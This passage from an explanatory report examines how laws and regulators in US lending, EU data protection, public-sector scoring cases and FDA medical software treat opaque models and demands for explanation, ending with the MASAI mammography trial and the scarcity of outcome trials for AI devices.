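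The average prediction is 0.10 when neither input is known. It rises to 0.20 if the lender enters only the applicant's card use, and to 0.16 if it enters only her debt. Card use therefore adds 0.10 if the lender enters it first, and 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24 if the lender enters it after debt. Its Shapley share is the average of the two, 0.17. Debt adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its share is 0.13. The two shares add up to 0.30, which is the gap between the average risk of 0.10 and the applicant's 0.40. Card use has the larger share, so it is the main reason for the refusal.

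Now suppose the lender chooses a different reference group. The network, the applicant and her predicted risk of 0.40 stay the same, but the averages change.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input known | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Only card use known | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Only debt known | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Both known | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shapley share of card use | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Shapley share of debt | 0.13 | 0.19 |

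Debt is now the main reason. The figures would shift this way if people in the second group owed less than people in the first but used their cards more heavily. Compared with the second group, the applicant's debt would then stand out more and her card use less.

A lender can truthfully give different reasons for the same refusal, because the reasons depend partly on which other people it compares the applicant with. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants.

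The choice of reference group hardly matters in a model with two inputs, because the lender would probably list both. It matters much more when the model has thirty inputs and the notice has room for about four. Suppose an unpaid phone bill ranks fourth with one reference group and sixth with another. If the bill belongs to a stranger with a similar name, the applicant will learn of the mistake from the notice only if the lender uses the first group. A lender could even pick the reference group that keeps an embarrassing reason off the list, and an applicant who saw only the notice couldn't tell.

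Changing the reference group can reorder the reasons drawn from a simple points-based scorecard, just as it can with a neural network. In a scorecard, the Shapley share of an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. But a reviewer, or an applicant's lawyer, can redo the scorecard's sum by hand and see how each choice of group changes the reasons.

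Unlike the network in the example, a scorecard of that kind also has no interactions between inputs. With the first reference group, card use alone adds 0.10 and debt alone adds 0.06, but together they add 0.30. The extra 0.14 comes from the combination, and Shapley's method assigns half of it to each input. The network may have learned that heavy card use is fairly harmless in people with little debt and dangerous in people with a lot. A notice that lists the two factors separately does not include this information, and Regulation B does not require it to.

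An exact calculation also needs the average prediction for every possible set of known inputs. Two inputs make four sets, but thirty make more than a billion, so lenders often have to estimate the shares from a sample. Even exact shares would be faithful to the network only in the sense that they add up to its output. They do not describe how the network reached it. A lender that wants to rely on the shares can at least repeat the calculation with different samples and reference groups and check whether the same four reasons rank highest. If they do not, the lender has grounds to doubt that the notice gives the principal reasons.

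### How US bank supervisors treat opaque models

A bank's own staff must approve a model before the bank uses it on anyone. This approval is part of model risk management, the procedures by which a bank tests, approves and monitors its models. From April 2011, US banks followed a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new letter is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

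SR 26-2 states that it contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. A bank therefore does not violate it merely by approving a network it does not understand. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking, so a large bank would be unwise to ignore the letter.

The letter defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Under this definition, a notice that gives an applicant the wrong reason is a problem if it leads to a fine or a lawsuit. The guidance therefore serves a different purpose from ECOA, since a network could produce poor notices even if it earned back far more than its review costs, and a bank could lose heavily on a scorecard whose reasons are clear.

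SR 26-2 treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for closer scrutiny of models that affect large portfolios or important decisions. The reviewers should be experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. To validate a model, they examine whether its design is sound, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring its performance as customers and markets change.

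Opacity comes up in the first part because reviewers can assess the theory behind the design of only some models. A formula in which risk rises with debt and falls with income, for example, can be defended on economic grounds before anyone tests it. Nobody can defend a network's thousands of weights in this way. The letter accepts that for some models, other evidence may be more practical, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models".

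The "or" means a bank could either offer SHAP results as evidence that its network relies on sensible factors, or leave the network unexplained and compare it with another model, such as its old scorecard. The bank might run both models on last year's applications and study the cases where they disagree. If the network approved 2,000 people whom the scorecard would have refused, and they repaid as reliably as other customers, the bank would have good evidence for the network without knowing which factors led it to approve them.

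Outcome validation, or checking predictions against what happened, is harder for loans than for weather forecasts. A bank may wait a year or more for a borrower to default, and by then the economy may have changed. It also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the network wrongly refuses nurses who work night shifts, the bank will have no repayment records from those nurses to expose the error. An explanation that listed "irregular hours" among the main reasons for refusal might reveal it.

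Many banks buy their models, and a seller may keep the code and data secret. SR 26-2 applies the same principles to purchased models and advises banks to understand each model's design and data as well as its performance. A bank with enough bargaining power can require more disclosure in the contract.

A footnote in the letter excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because they are new and changing quickly. The letter covers other kinds of AI, so it applies to a network that estimates the risk of default from thirty numbers, but not to a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a refusal, although the language model is likely to be much harder to understand. The letter leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems through their usual governance.

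The exclusion does not affect the duty to applicants. If a loan officer follows the language model's recommendation, the lender still owes the applicant the actual reasons. The lender could ask the model for them, but the answer might be a fluent explanation that has little to do with what produced the recommendation.

### Canada's guideline

Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has taken a different approach. Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management* reports that OSFI published the final version of its model guideline on 11 September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and will cover all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and the branches of foreign banks. The existing version applies only to institutions that take deposits.

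OSFI's *Guideline E-23* addresses explainability at almost every stage of a model's life. Whoever proposes an AI model should consider how explainable it needs to be. Developers should work to explainability requirements, which can vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Reviewers, who must be independent of the developers, should check whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. When the bank deploys the model, it should give the explanations to the people who need them.

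The guideline allows opaque models, but institutions should consider alternative controls for "black box approaches". They may approve a model with known weaknesses if they have safeguards in place or can justify its use. For instance, a bank might let a network set credit limits only within a narrow range, or have a person review each refusal. Opacity would then matter to the decision by the equal-accuracy test.

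OSFI was stricter than the US agencies about generative AI and purchased models. In its published replies to comments on the draft, OSFI said that its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm, so language models get no general exemption. Firms had asked how to treat black-box models from outside suppliers and what to do if a supplier would not share documents. OSFI made no exception for either case, and each institution is responsible for getting the documentation it needs.

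In practice the two countries may be closer than their texts suggest. Both match scrutiny to risk, and neither sets a minimum level of explanation. However, the Canadian reviewer has to decide whether the model is explainable enough, while the American reviewer can rely on a benchmark without considering that question.

### Which models lenders use

Lenders rarely publish details of their models, and public evidence about what they use is thin. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) give the best summary in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, for which they reviewed earlier research and then conducted interviews. They report that scorecards, decision trees and other interpretable models remain common in regulated lending because auditors can follow them easily. Lenders that use more complex models now routinely add post-hoc explanations, and SHAP is widely used. For fraud detection, where speed matters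 and criminals keep changing their methods, institutions typically choose complex models, including deep neural networks.

The duty to give reasons is probably part of why the same bank may use a neural network to catch fraud and a scorecard to approve loans. But fraud teams also have far more transactions to learn from, and usually find out sooner whether they were right. The bank might have chosen a scorecard for loans even without the duty, especially as researchers disagree about how much using an interpretable model reduces accuracy.

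Between April and November 2025, Evite and colleagues interviewed twenty people who worked with AI in banks, software suppliers, consultancies and other financial firms. They asked each person to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain the order. Most treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, and saw a system that lacked either as a liability, however clear its explanations. If a system met both conditions, ease of understanding tended to determine whether colleagues would accept it.

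One interviewee, who certifies AI systems, said that a financial firm "would just not get the approval" for a system without explainability. Two others reported that European supervisors do not allow black-box models, such as neural networks, in decision-making. Both worked for the same bank, however, and may have been describing the bank's interpretation of what its supervisors want rather than a blanket rule. European lenders also have to consider a court judgment on their obligations to people they score automatically.

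A developer at another bank described a project in Asia, where rules on automated decisions were looser. His team built an opaque model to pre-approve customers for credit cards, using signals such as how often they logged in to the bank's app or visited a cash machine. The bank's card business grew by 40%, and its losses stayed within the limits it had set. Another interviewee said regulators in the region seldom asked him how a model worked. In the United States, the bank would have had to consider what to write to customers it turned down. It could lawfully cite "too few visits to a cash machine" if that were the true reason, but this would be awkward to tell a customer.

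Even in that project, the developer had to explain the model to his own colleagues. He showed the business team SHAP charts, but they did not understand them because they were used to the coefficients of older statistical models. He then sorted the inputs by hand into those that raised the score steadily, those that lowered it and those with a more complicated effect. Another interviewee's company used language models to turn Shapley shares into plain sentences. This makes the shares easier to read but adds a second opaque model, which can introduce errors. One participant stressed that someone has to keep checking the results by hand.

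The sample is small and mostly European, and people in regulated firms have reason to tell researchers that they take compliance seriously. The interviews are better evidence of how professionals describe their choices than of what they choose.

A larger survey gives a different impression. FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times, questioned 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that 63% would consider a less transparent model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. Ten per cent said AI already made credit or risk decisions by itself at scale in their banks, and 76% expected this within five years. The research was sponsored by SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI software to banks and benefit if banks believe that their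 rivals are adopting AI quickly and that they need better tools to control it.

The survey also found that 299 of the 300 banks use AI in credit and risk decisions (Gibson, 2026, *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*). This figure reveals little about which types of model the banks use, because it combines older predictive methods with language models and agents. It also covers much more than lending to individuals, and a bank doesn't have to send anyone an adverse action notice when it uses a network to forecast its own cash needs.

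A survey by the accounting software company Sage seems to contradict the 63%, but it asked a different group a different question. *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency* (Davison, 2026) reports that 71% of the finance leaders Sage surveyed would turn down a tool that was right 99% of the time but gave no reasons for its answers. Sage's question, as reported, left out how accurate the alternative would be, while FT Longitude's included the condition that the opaque model performed better. Someone could turn down Sage's tool because they expected to find an equally good explainable one, and still accept a black box that made the bank more money.

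Neither survey applies the equal-accuracy test. The 63% who would consider a black box may be willing to give up some transparency for a gain and still value it. The question was also hypothetical and did not ask them to set aside the law. In the same survey, 77% gave regulatory or compliance concerns as a reason to limit what AI may decide alone, so some executives who would consider a black box may not expect to use one for consumer loans.

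## What explanation can people demand under European law or from a public body?

An American lender owes specific reasons to every applicant it refuses, whether a person or a program made the decision. European data protection law covers many more kinds of decision, from phone contracts to job applications, but it gives people a right to an explanation only when a machine made the decision. Public bodies also owe people fair procedures, and courts in the United States and the Netherlands have had to decide whether a government can meet that duty while using a score that outsiders cannot check.

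### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involvement.

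Companies and public bodies can still automate such a decision, but only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for a human to step in, give her side and contest the result.

They must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", both when they collect the data and later if the person asks. For years it was unclear what this meant. The GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in its preamble, which is not binding by itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter and two colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no right to have a particular decision explained.

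The word "solely" left another gap, because a credit-scoring company could say that it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision, while the bank could say that it did not know how the score was calculated. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German scoring company SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score now counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract.

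Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the EU's digital laws. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the amendments would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states settled their position on the amendments on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*). Negotiations between the EU institutions come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and the existing Article 22 applies until they end.

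### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay. The woman, called CK in the court papers, asked how the agency had reached that conclusion. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her, and the agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret.

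The agency had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, then ruled that the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had given her no more information since the decision. CK sued again.

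The Vienna court hearing this second case appointed an expert to list the information the agency had to give her. He asked for the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also asked for a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's explanation. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

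In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. The person must be able to tell which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand them. Complexity also does not excuse a company from explaining. The CFPB took the same view of American lenders in the circular it later withdrew.

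The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed, so a company could give it even for an opaque model. It would also tell an applicant more than the American notice does.

The judgment still leaves the company some choice. Suppose a scoring company's pass mark is 60 and a customer has 52 points. Two more years at her address would add eight points, and so would a postcode across the river. If the company mentions only the time at her address, she will probably wait two years and apply again. If it mentions the other postcode, she may suspect that postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, and complain. The court's phrase "actually applied" rules out an invented explanation, but the court did not say how a company should choose among several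 true ones.

CK's contradictory score raised the further problem that a person who cannot check an explanation may receive a false one. The court held that she could obtain the credit profile the agency had sent to the phone operator, and that the agency had to explain why that profile differed from the score it had sent her. The court did not adopt the expert's list or say that everyone must receive enough material to verify the explanation themselves.

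The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore have to rely on an official who has seen the formula to tell her whether the agency's account of it is true. This procedure addresses secrecy, but the official would not be able to follow the formula either if it were a large neural network.

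### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act divides its duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Suppose a software firm sells a hospital a neural network that ranks job applications, and the hospital turns down a nurse the network ranked low. The Act classifies such recruitment software as "high-risk". Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, also includes uses in education, policing, migration, credit scoring and public benefits.

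Under Article 13, the software firm must make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The firm's instructions must give the system's accuracy in tests, any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A firm could argue that it meets Article 13 by telling the hospital what a ranking means, how often it is right and when to distrust it, without saying why the network ranks one nurse above another. Nobody has tested that argument in court, and the technical standards that might settle it are late.

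Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, concerns the person at the hospital who oversees the network. The firm must design the system so that she can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its rankings correctly, overrule them and stop the system. For systems that identify someone remotely from a face or other bodily feature, the article requires more human checking rather than more explanation. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

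Article 86 gives the nurse her own right to ask the hospital, though not the software firm, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. She has this right only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a manager made the final choice. It does not apply to systems that help run critical infrastructure such as the water supply, or to the extent that other EU law already gives her the same right.

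People may have to wait to use the AI Act's right to an explanation. The Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons are that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the change also postpones the rules for classifying a system as high-risk.

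Article 86 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The nurse therefore formally has a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. Deployers' duty to tell people that they are subject to such a system has also been postponed, so she might not know that there is a system to ask about.

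If the software firm first sells its network before December 2027 and then leaves the design essentially unchanged, the Act's high-risk rules will not apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and that deadline would cover a public hospital. A private hospital could keep using the old network indefinitely.

### Three public scoring systems in court

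In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in a car that someone had used in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report to the judge included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the maker kept the calculation secret.

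The secret formula was fairly simple. The maker's guide for practitioners describes its formula for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, and scores for past violence, for education and work, and for failures to comply with supervision, but it leaves out the weights. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

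In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, reasoning that he could check the answers and criminal record that went into the score, even if he could not see how COMPAS combined them. It held that judges may consider the score but may not let it determine a sentence, and must give other reasons for it. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same six years without the score. Wisconsin continued to use COMPAS, but reports containing the score must now carry a written warning to judges that, among other things, the method is secret, the score describes groups rather than individuals, and some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders too harshly.

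Teachers in Houston did better. Their school district used EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that compared the test progress of each teacher's pupils with the state average. A low score could help end a teacher's career. SAS kept its equations and code secret even from the district, which admitted that nobody could independently verify a score.

The teachers' experts could not recalculate the EVAAS scores because SAS kept the model secret. Even if SAS had published it, most teachers would have struggled to understand such a complex statistical model. Mistakes were also hard to correct because the model estimated all the scores together. Fixing one teacher's data meant rerunning the model for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change her colleagues' scores.

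In May 2017 a federal court let the teachers take their claim about unfair procedure to trial. The judge thought that a teacher facing dismissal needed a way to check her score for errors. He rejected their separate claim that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching for the district to use at all, because he thought a district could rationally use an imperfect measure. He also held that SAS could keep its method secret. If a secret method was incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy was to stop the district using it for dismissals.

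The district settled that October, after its contract for EVAAS had lapsed. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable. This condition is close to the equal-accuracy test, since the same score would become usable once teachers could check it.

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records on taxes, benefits, housing, debts and other matters to pick out people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. If the system flagged someone, an analyst reviewed the case and could file a risk report, which stayed on a register for up to two years. The government did not automatically tell people they were on the register.

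The government also refused to publish the risk model or the indicators, saying fraudsters would learn to avoid them. Campaign groups and a trade union sued, and said the system might use deep learning. The government denied this and referred to a simple decision tree. The judges could not tell who was right, because they had not seen the model either.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that people could not defend themselves because the law gave them too little insight into how the system worked. It also found that outsiders could not check whether the system singled out people for being poor or from migrant families. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

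### Does the law require interpretable networks?

As far as outsiders could tell, none of these three systems was a neural network. The details the Vienna expert requested suggest that CK's score also came from something like a points table. The cases therefore only weakly support the common claim that courts have banned black boxes. In Jenna Burrell's terms, they mostly concerned deliberate secrecy, which a government can end by publishing the model or buying a different one.

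An interpretable model would not have changed the SyRI ruling. If the government was telling the truth, SyRI already used one, and the government lost because it would not show the model to anyone. A school district could publish a neural network's weights and each teacher's data, and any teacher could then hire a programmer to rerun the network and confirm her score exactly. That would answer the complaint that the Houston scores were unverifiable, but she still would not know why her score was low. A court might well find this unsatisfactory, though the Houston judge did not have to consider it.

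Of these rulings, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment creates the most difficulty for companies that use neural networks. It requires a company to give a true account of how it used a person's data, however complex the process was. A company that cannot do this for its network cannot lawfully let the network make significant decisions alone. It can switch to a scorecard, find a post-hoc explanation that it can show to be faithful, or give a human real control over the decision. The law leaves that choice to the company, but a cautious company may well choose the scorecard, so the duty to explain can still push companies towards interpretable models.

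Timing may also explain why networks are absent from the case law. The three public systems date from before governments made much use of neural networks, and such cases take years.

### A power to contest, or more paperwork

The Court of Justice sees the main purpose of the explanation as letting people give their side and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without knowing the reasons. Austria's social affairs ministry takes a similar view of Article 86 in its manual for businesses, which says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action (Sozialministerium). CK, for example, would never have learned that the agency had described her credit differently to her and to the phone company if she had not asked.

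Her case also supports the sceptics. She won in October 2019, but more than five years later she was still in court over what the agency had to tell her about a €10 contract. Few people would persist that long. Loomis's challenge led to a warning label on future reports but did not change his sentence. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc doubts that Article 86 will add much, because the GDPR already offers an equivalent right and the new one covers only high-risk systems. Companies can also prepare standard explanations that are accurate and easy to read but give little help to anyone who wants to challenge a decision.

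The two clearest victories suggest that getting an explanation matters less than what happens when an authority fails to give one. Neither the Houston teachers nor the people of the Dutch neighbourhoods ever learned how the systems had scored them. They won because the authorities could not or would not let anyone check the systems, and because a court could stop a system's use on that ground. The Wisconsin court had the same power but thought a warning was enough, since a judge with other evidence decided the sentence. How much this protected Loomis depends on how far judges can disregard a score they have seen.

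Both successful lawsuits also came from groups, a union in Houston and a coalition in The Hague, so neither depended on one person making sense of a letter. The GDPR offers another collective route, because data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company. An authority with the formula and the records could test whether a postcode lowers the scores of people in one district by eight points, which a customer could only guess from an explanation of her own score.

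## Why does medicine accept opaque models for some tasks and not for others?

In medicine, a regulator reviews many products before hospitals can use them, so patients have less need to demand an explanation afterwards. Under US rules, an opaque network can read scans if the regulator authorises it as a medical device. Software that recommends tests or treatments from a patient's records can skip that review only if doctors can check the basis for its advice. Opacity therefore affects whether a medical network needs review more than whether hospitals can use it.

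### The four criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. In December 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the FDA interprets the exemption. The guidance is not binding, but developers can use it to see which products the agency intends to regulate. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in the law.

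| Criterion | Software that can meet it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse medical images or signals | Suggests follow-up from a radiologist's written report | Measures a lump on a scan |
| 2. It uses accepted medical information | Uses a diagnosis and a laboratory result | Uses information from sources that nobody can verify |
| 3. It offers recommendations to a health professional | Ranks treatments for arthritis | Advises patients directly |
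| 4. It lets the professional review the basis of its advice | Ranks cancer drugs and shows the studies behind the ranking | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |

The FDA applies the first criterion according to the type of input, not the complexity of the model. Software that analyses an image, or a signal such as a heart trace, is therefore a device however well its output is explained. A simple formula that measures a lump on a scan and a network with millions of weights are both devices. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is ordinary medical information, but a monitor's readings every half hour form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device.

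The second criterion can also affect neural networks, because accepted sources must support the relevance of the inputs. Suppose a developer finds that the time of day patients book appointments helps a network predict heart disease. The developer would probably have to either drop that input, even if this made the network less accurate, or go through device review. In a similar FDA example, software that predicts heart disease becomes a device if it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance.

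Under the third criterion, software must inform a professional's judgment rather than direct it. The FDA relaxed this rule in January 2026. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to regulate software that gives only that recommendation, provided the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington still concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision was not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

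### Could a neural network meet the fourth criterion?

Only the fourth criterion concerns opacity. A clinician must be able "to independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she relies mainly on her own judgment. The FDA recommends telling her what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the developers built it, which patients' data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and point out any that are missing. The FDA asks for this background even when the software is complex or its method is a trade secret.

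A developer could supply nearly all of this for a neural network without knowing how the network works. Suppose a network ranks three drugs for a patient with high blood pressure. The developer can tell the doctor that the network uses age, kidney function and past prescriptions, that the training data came from twelve clinics, and that it performed worse for patients over 80. The screen can also show that the patient's last kidney test is two years old. These facts would help the doctor decide how far to trust the ranking, though none explains why one drug came first.

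In one of the FDA's examples, software reads a woman's medical record, including the written report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider its advice. The FDA still classifies the software as a device because the doctor isn't given enough information about it. The developer does not disclose clearly enough which information the software takes from the record. It also does not say whether the test data were separate from the training data, or how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups. And the doctor cannot find out which variables most influenced the recommendation.

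The developer could solve the first two problems by disclosing more. The third requires an explanation of how the model reached its output for this particular patient. A scorecard would provide one immediately, but a network would probably need a feature attribution method such as SHAP. The FDA does not specify how faithful the explanation must be, but an unfaithful one could lead the doctor to check the wrong fact.

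A network could therefore probably meet the fourth criterion, but none of the FDA's three detailed examples of software that passes is clearly a neural network. One matches patients with kidney failure to treatment guidelines, another ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, and the third compares a lung disease patient's daily steps with those of similar patients. In each case the doctor can examine something outside the software, such as the guideline or the studies.

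The same approach might work for a language model. At an FDA town hall in March 2026, an official said that software using a large language model "may meet this criterion" if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). If the model suggests an antibiotic and links to a passage in a guideline, a doctor can read the passage, check the patient's allergies, and justify the prescription without knowing how the model arrived at it, much as a mathematician can accept the knot proof without the network that inspired it. But she can't tell from the passage whether the model overlooked a better drug.

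An explanation is also of little use when clinical staff have no time to read it. The FDA treats software that sounds an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device, because staff must act before they can review the basis for the alarm. The agency used to consider urgency under both the third and fourth criteria, but now considers it only under the fourth. It warns that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A three-line formula that triggers an emergency alarm therefore needs device review, while a neural network that advises on a chronic illness might not.

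Opacity can matter under the equal-accuracy test for software that works from records, because a developer could sell an equally accurate model without device review if doctors could follow its reasoning. Opacity makes no such difference for software that reads images, which is a device whether or not doctors can follow its reasoning.

### The MASAI mammography trial

Developers can also make the case for an opaque device by testing what happens to patients when doctors use it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial took place in Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers tested whether one radiologist could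 safely read most of them alone if AI was used.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network, a type of network commonly used for images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About 90% of examinations needed only one reader.

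The radiologists could see the score. According to Knowt's *MASAI Trial*, a set of study notes, the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. A mark shows a radiologist where to look, but not why the network flagged that spot. Because she can examine the spot herself and decide whether it looks like cancer, she can overrule the network without understanding it.

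The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2026) reports the results. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

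| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a preset margin, in this case 20%. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Since even 18% more was within the margin, AI-supported reading passed. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

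The AI group had statistically significantly higher sensitivity, mostly because radiologists found extra cancers at screening. Some of these cancers might never have harmed the women, in which case treating them did more harm than good. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and cites this as a sign of real benefit. Longer follow-up would be better evidence, since a small cancer may be one that doctors caught early or one that would never have grown.

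Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44.2%, with no significant increase in false positives, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research. A screening programme that is short of radiologists might adopt AI for the reduced workload alone, provided it missed no more cancers than before.

The trial tested radiologists and the network together, so the results include the effects of any automation bias. If the marks had led radiologists to overlook many cancers elsewhere in the breast, some of those cancers would have appeared later as interval cancers. Testing the network alone on old scans could not have shown how its marks affected radiologists.

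The evidence is weaker for other ways of using the network or other versions of it. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. This is an improvement, but the same rule would send different scans to two readers, so a programme that updates the software should check that the rule still works.

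Removing the radiologist would be a bigger change. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI reading alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. A programme that relied on AI alone would have no one to look at a suspicious spot and disagree with the network, so it would depend much more on the network's test results.

### Few devices have this kind of evidence

By 5 December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, and most have never had a trial like MASAI. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. Another 28 measured accuracy or some other indirect outcome. Radiology had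 1,059 of the authorised devices but only three trials.

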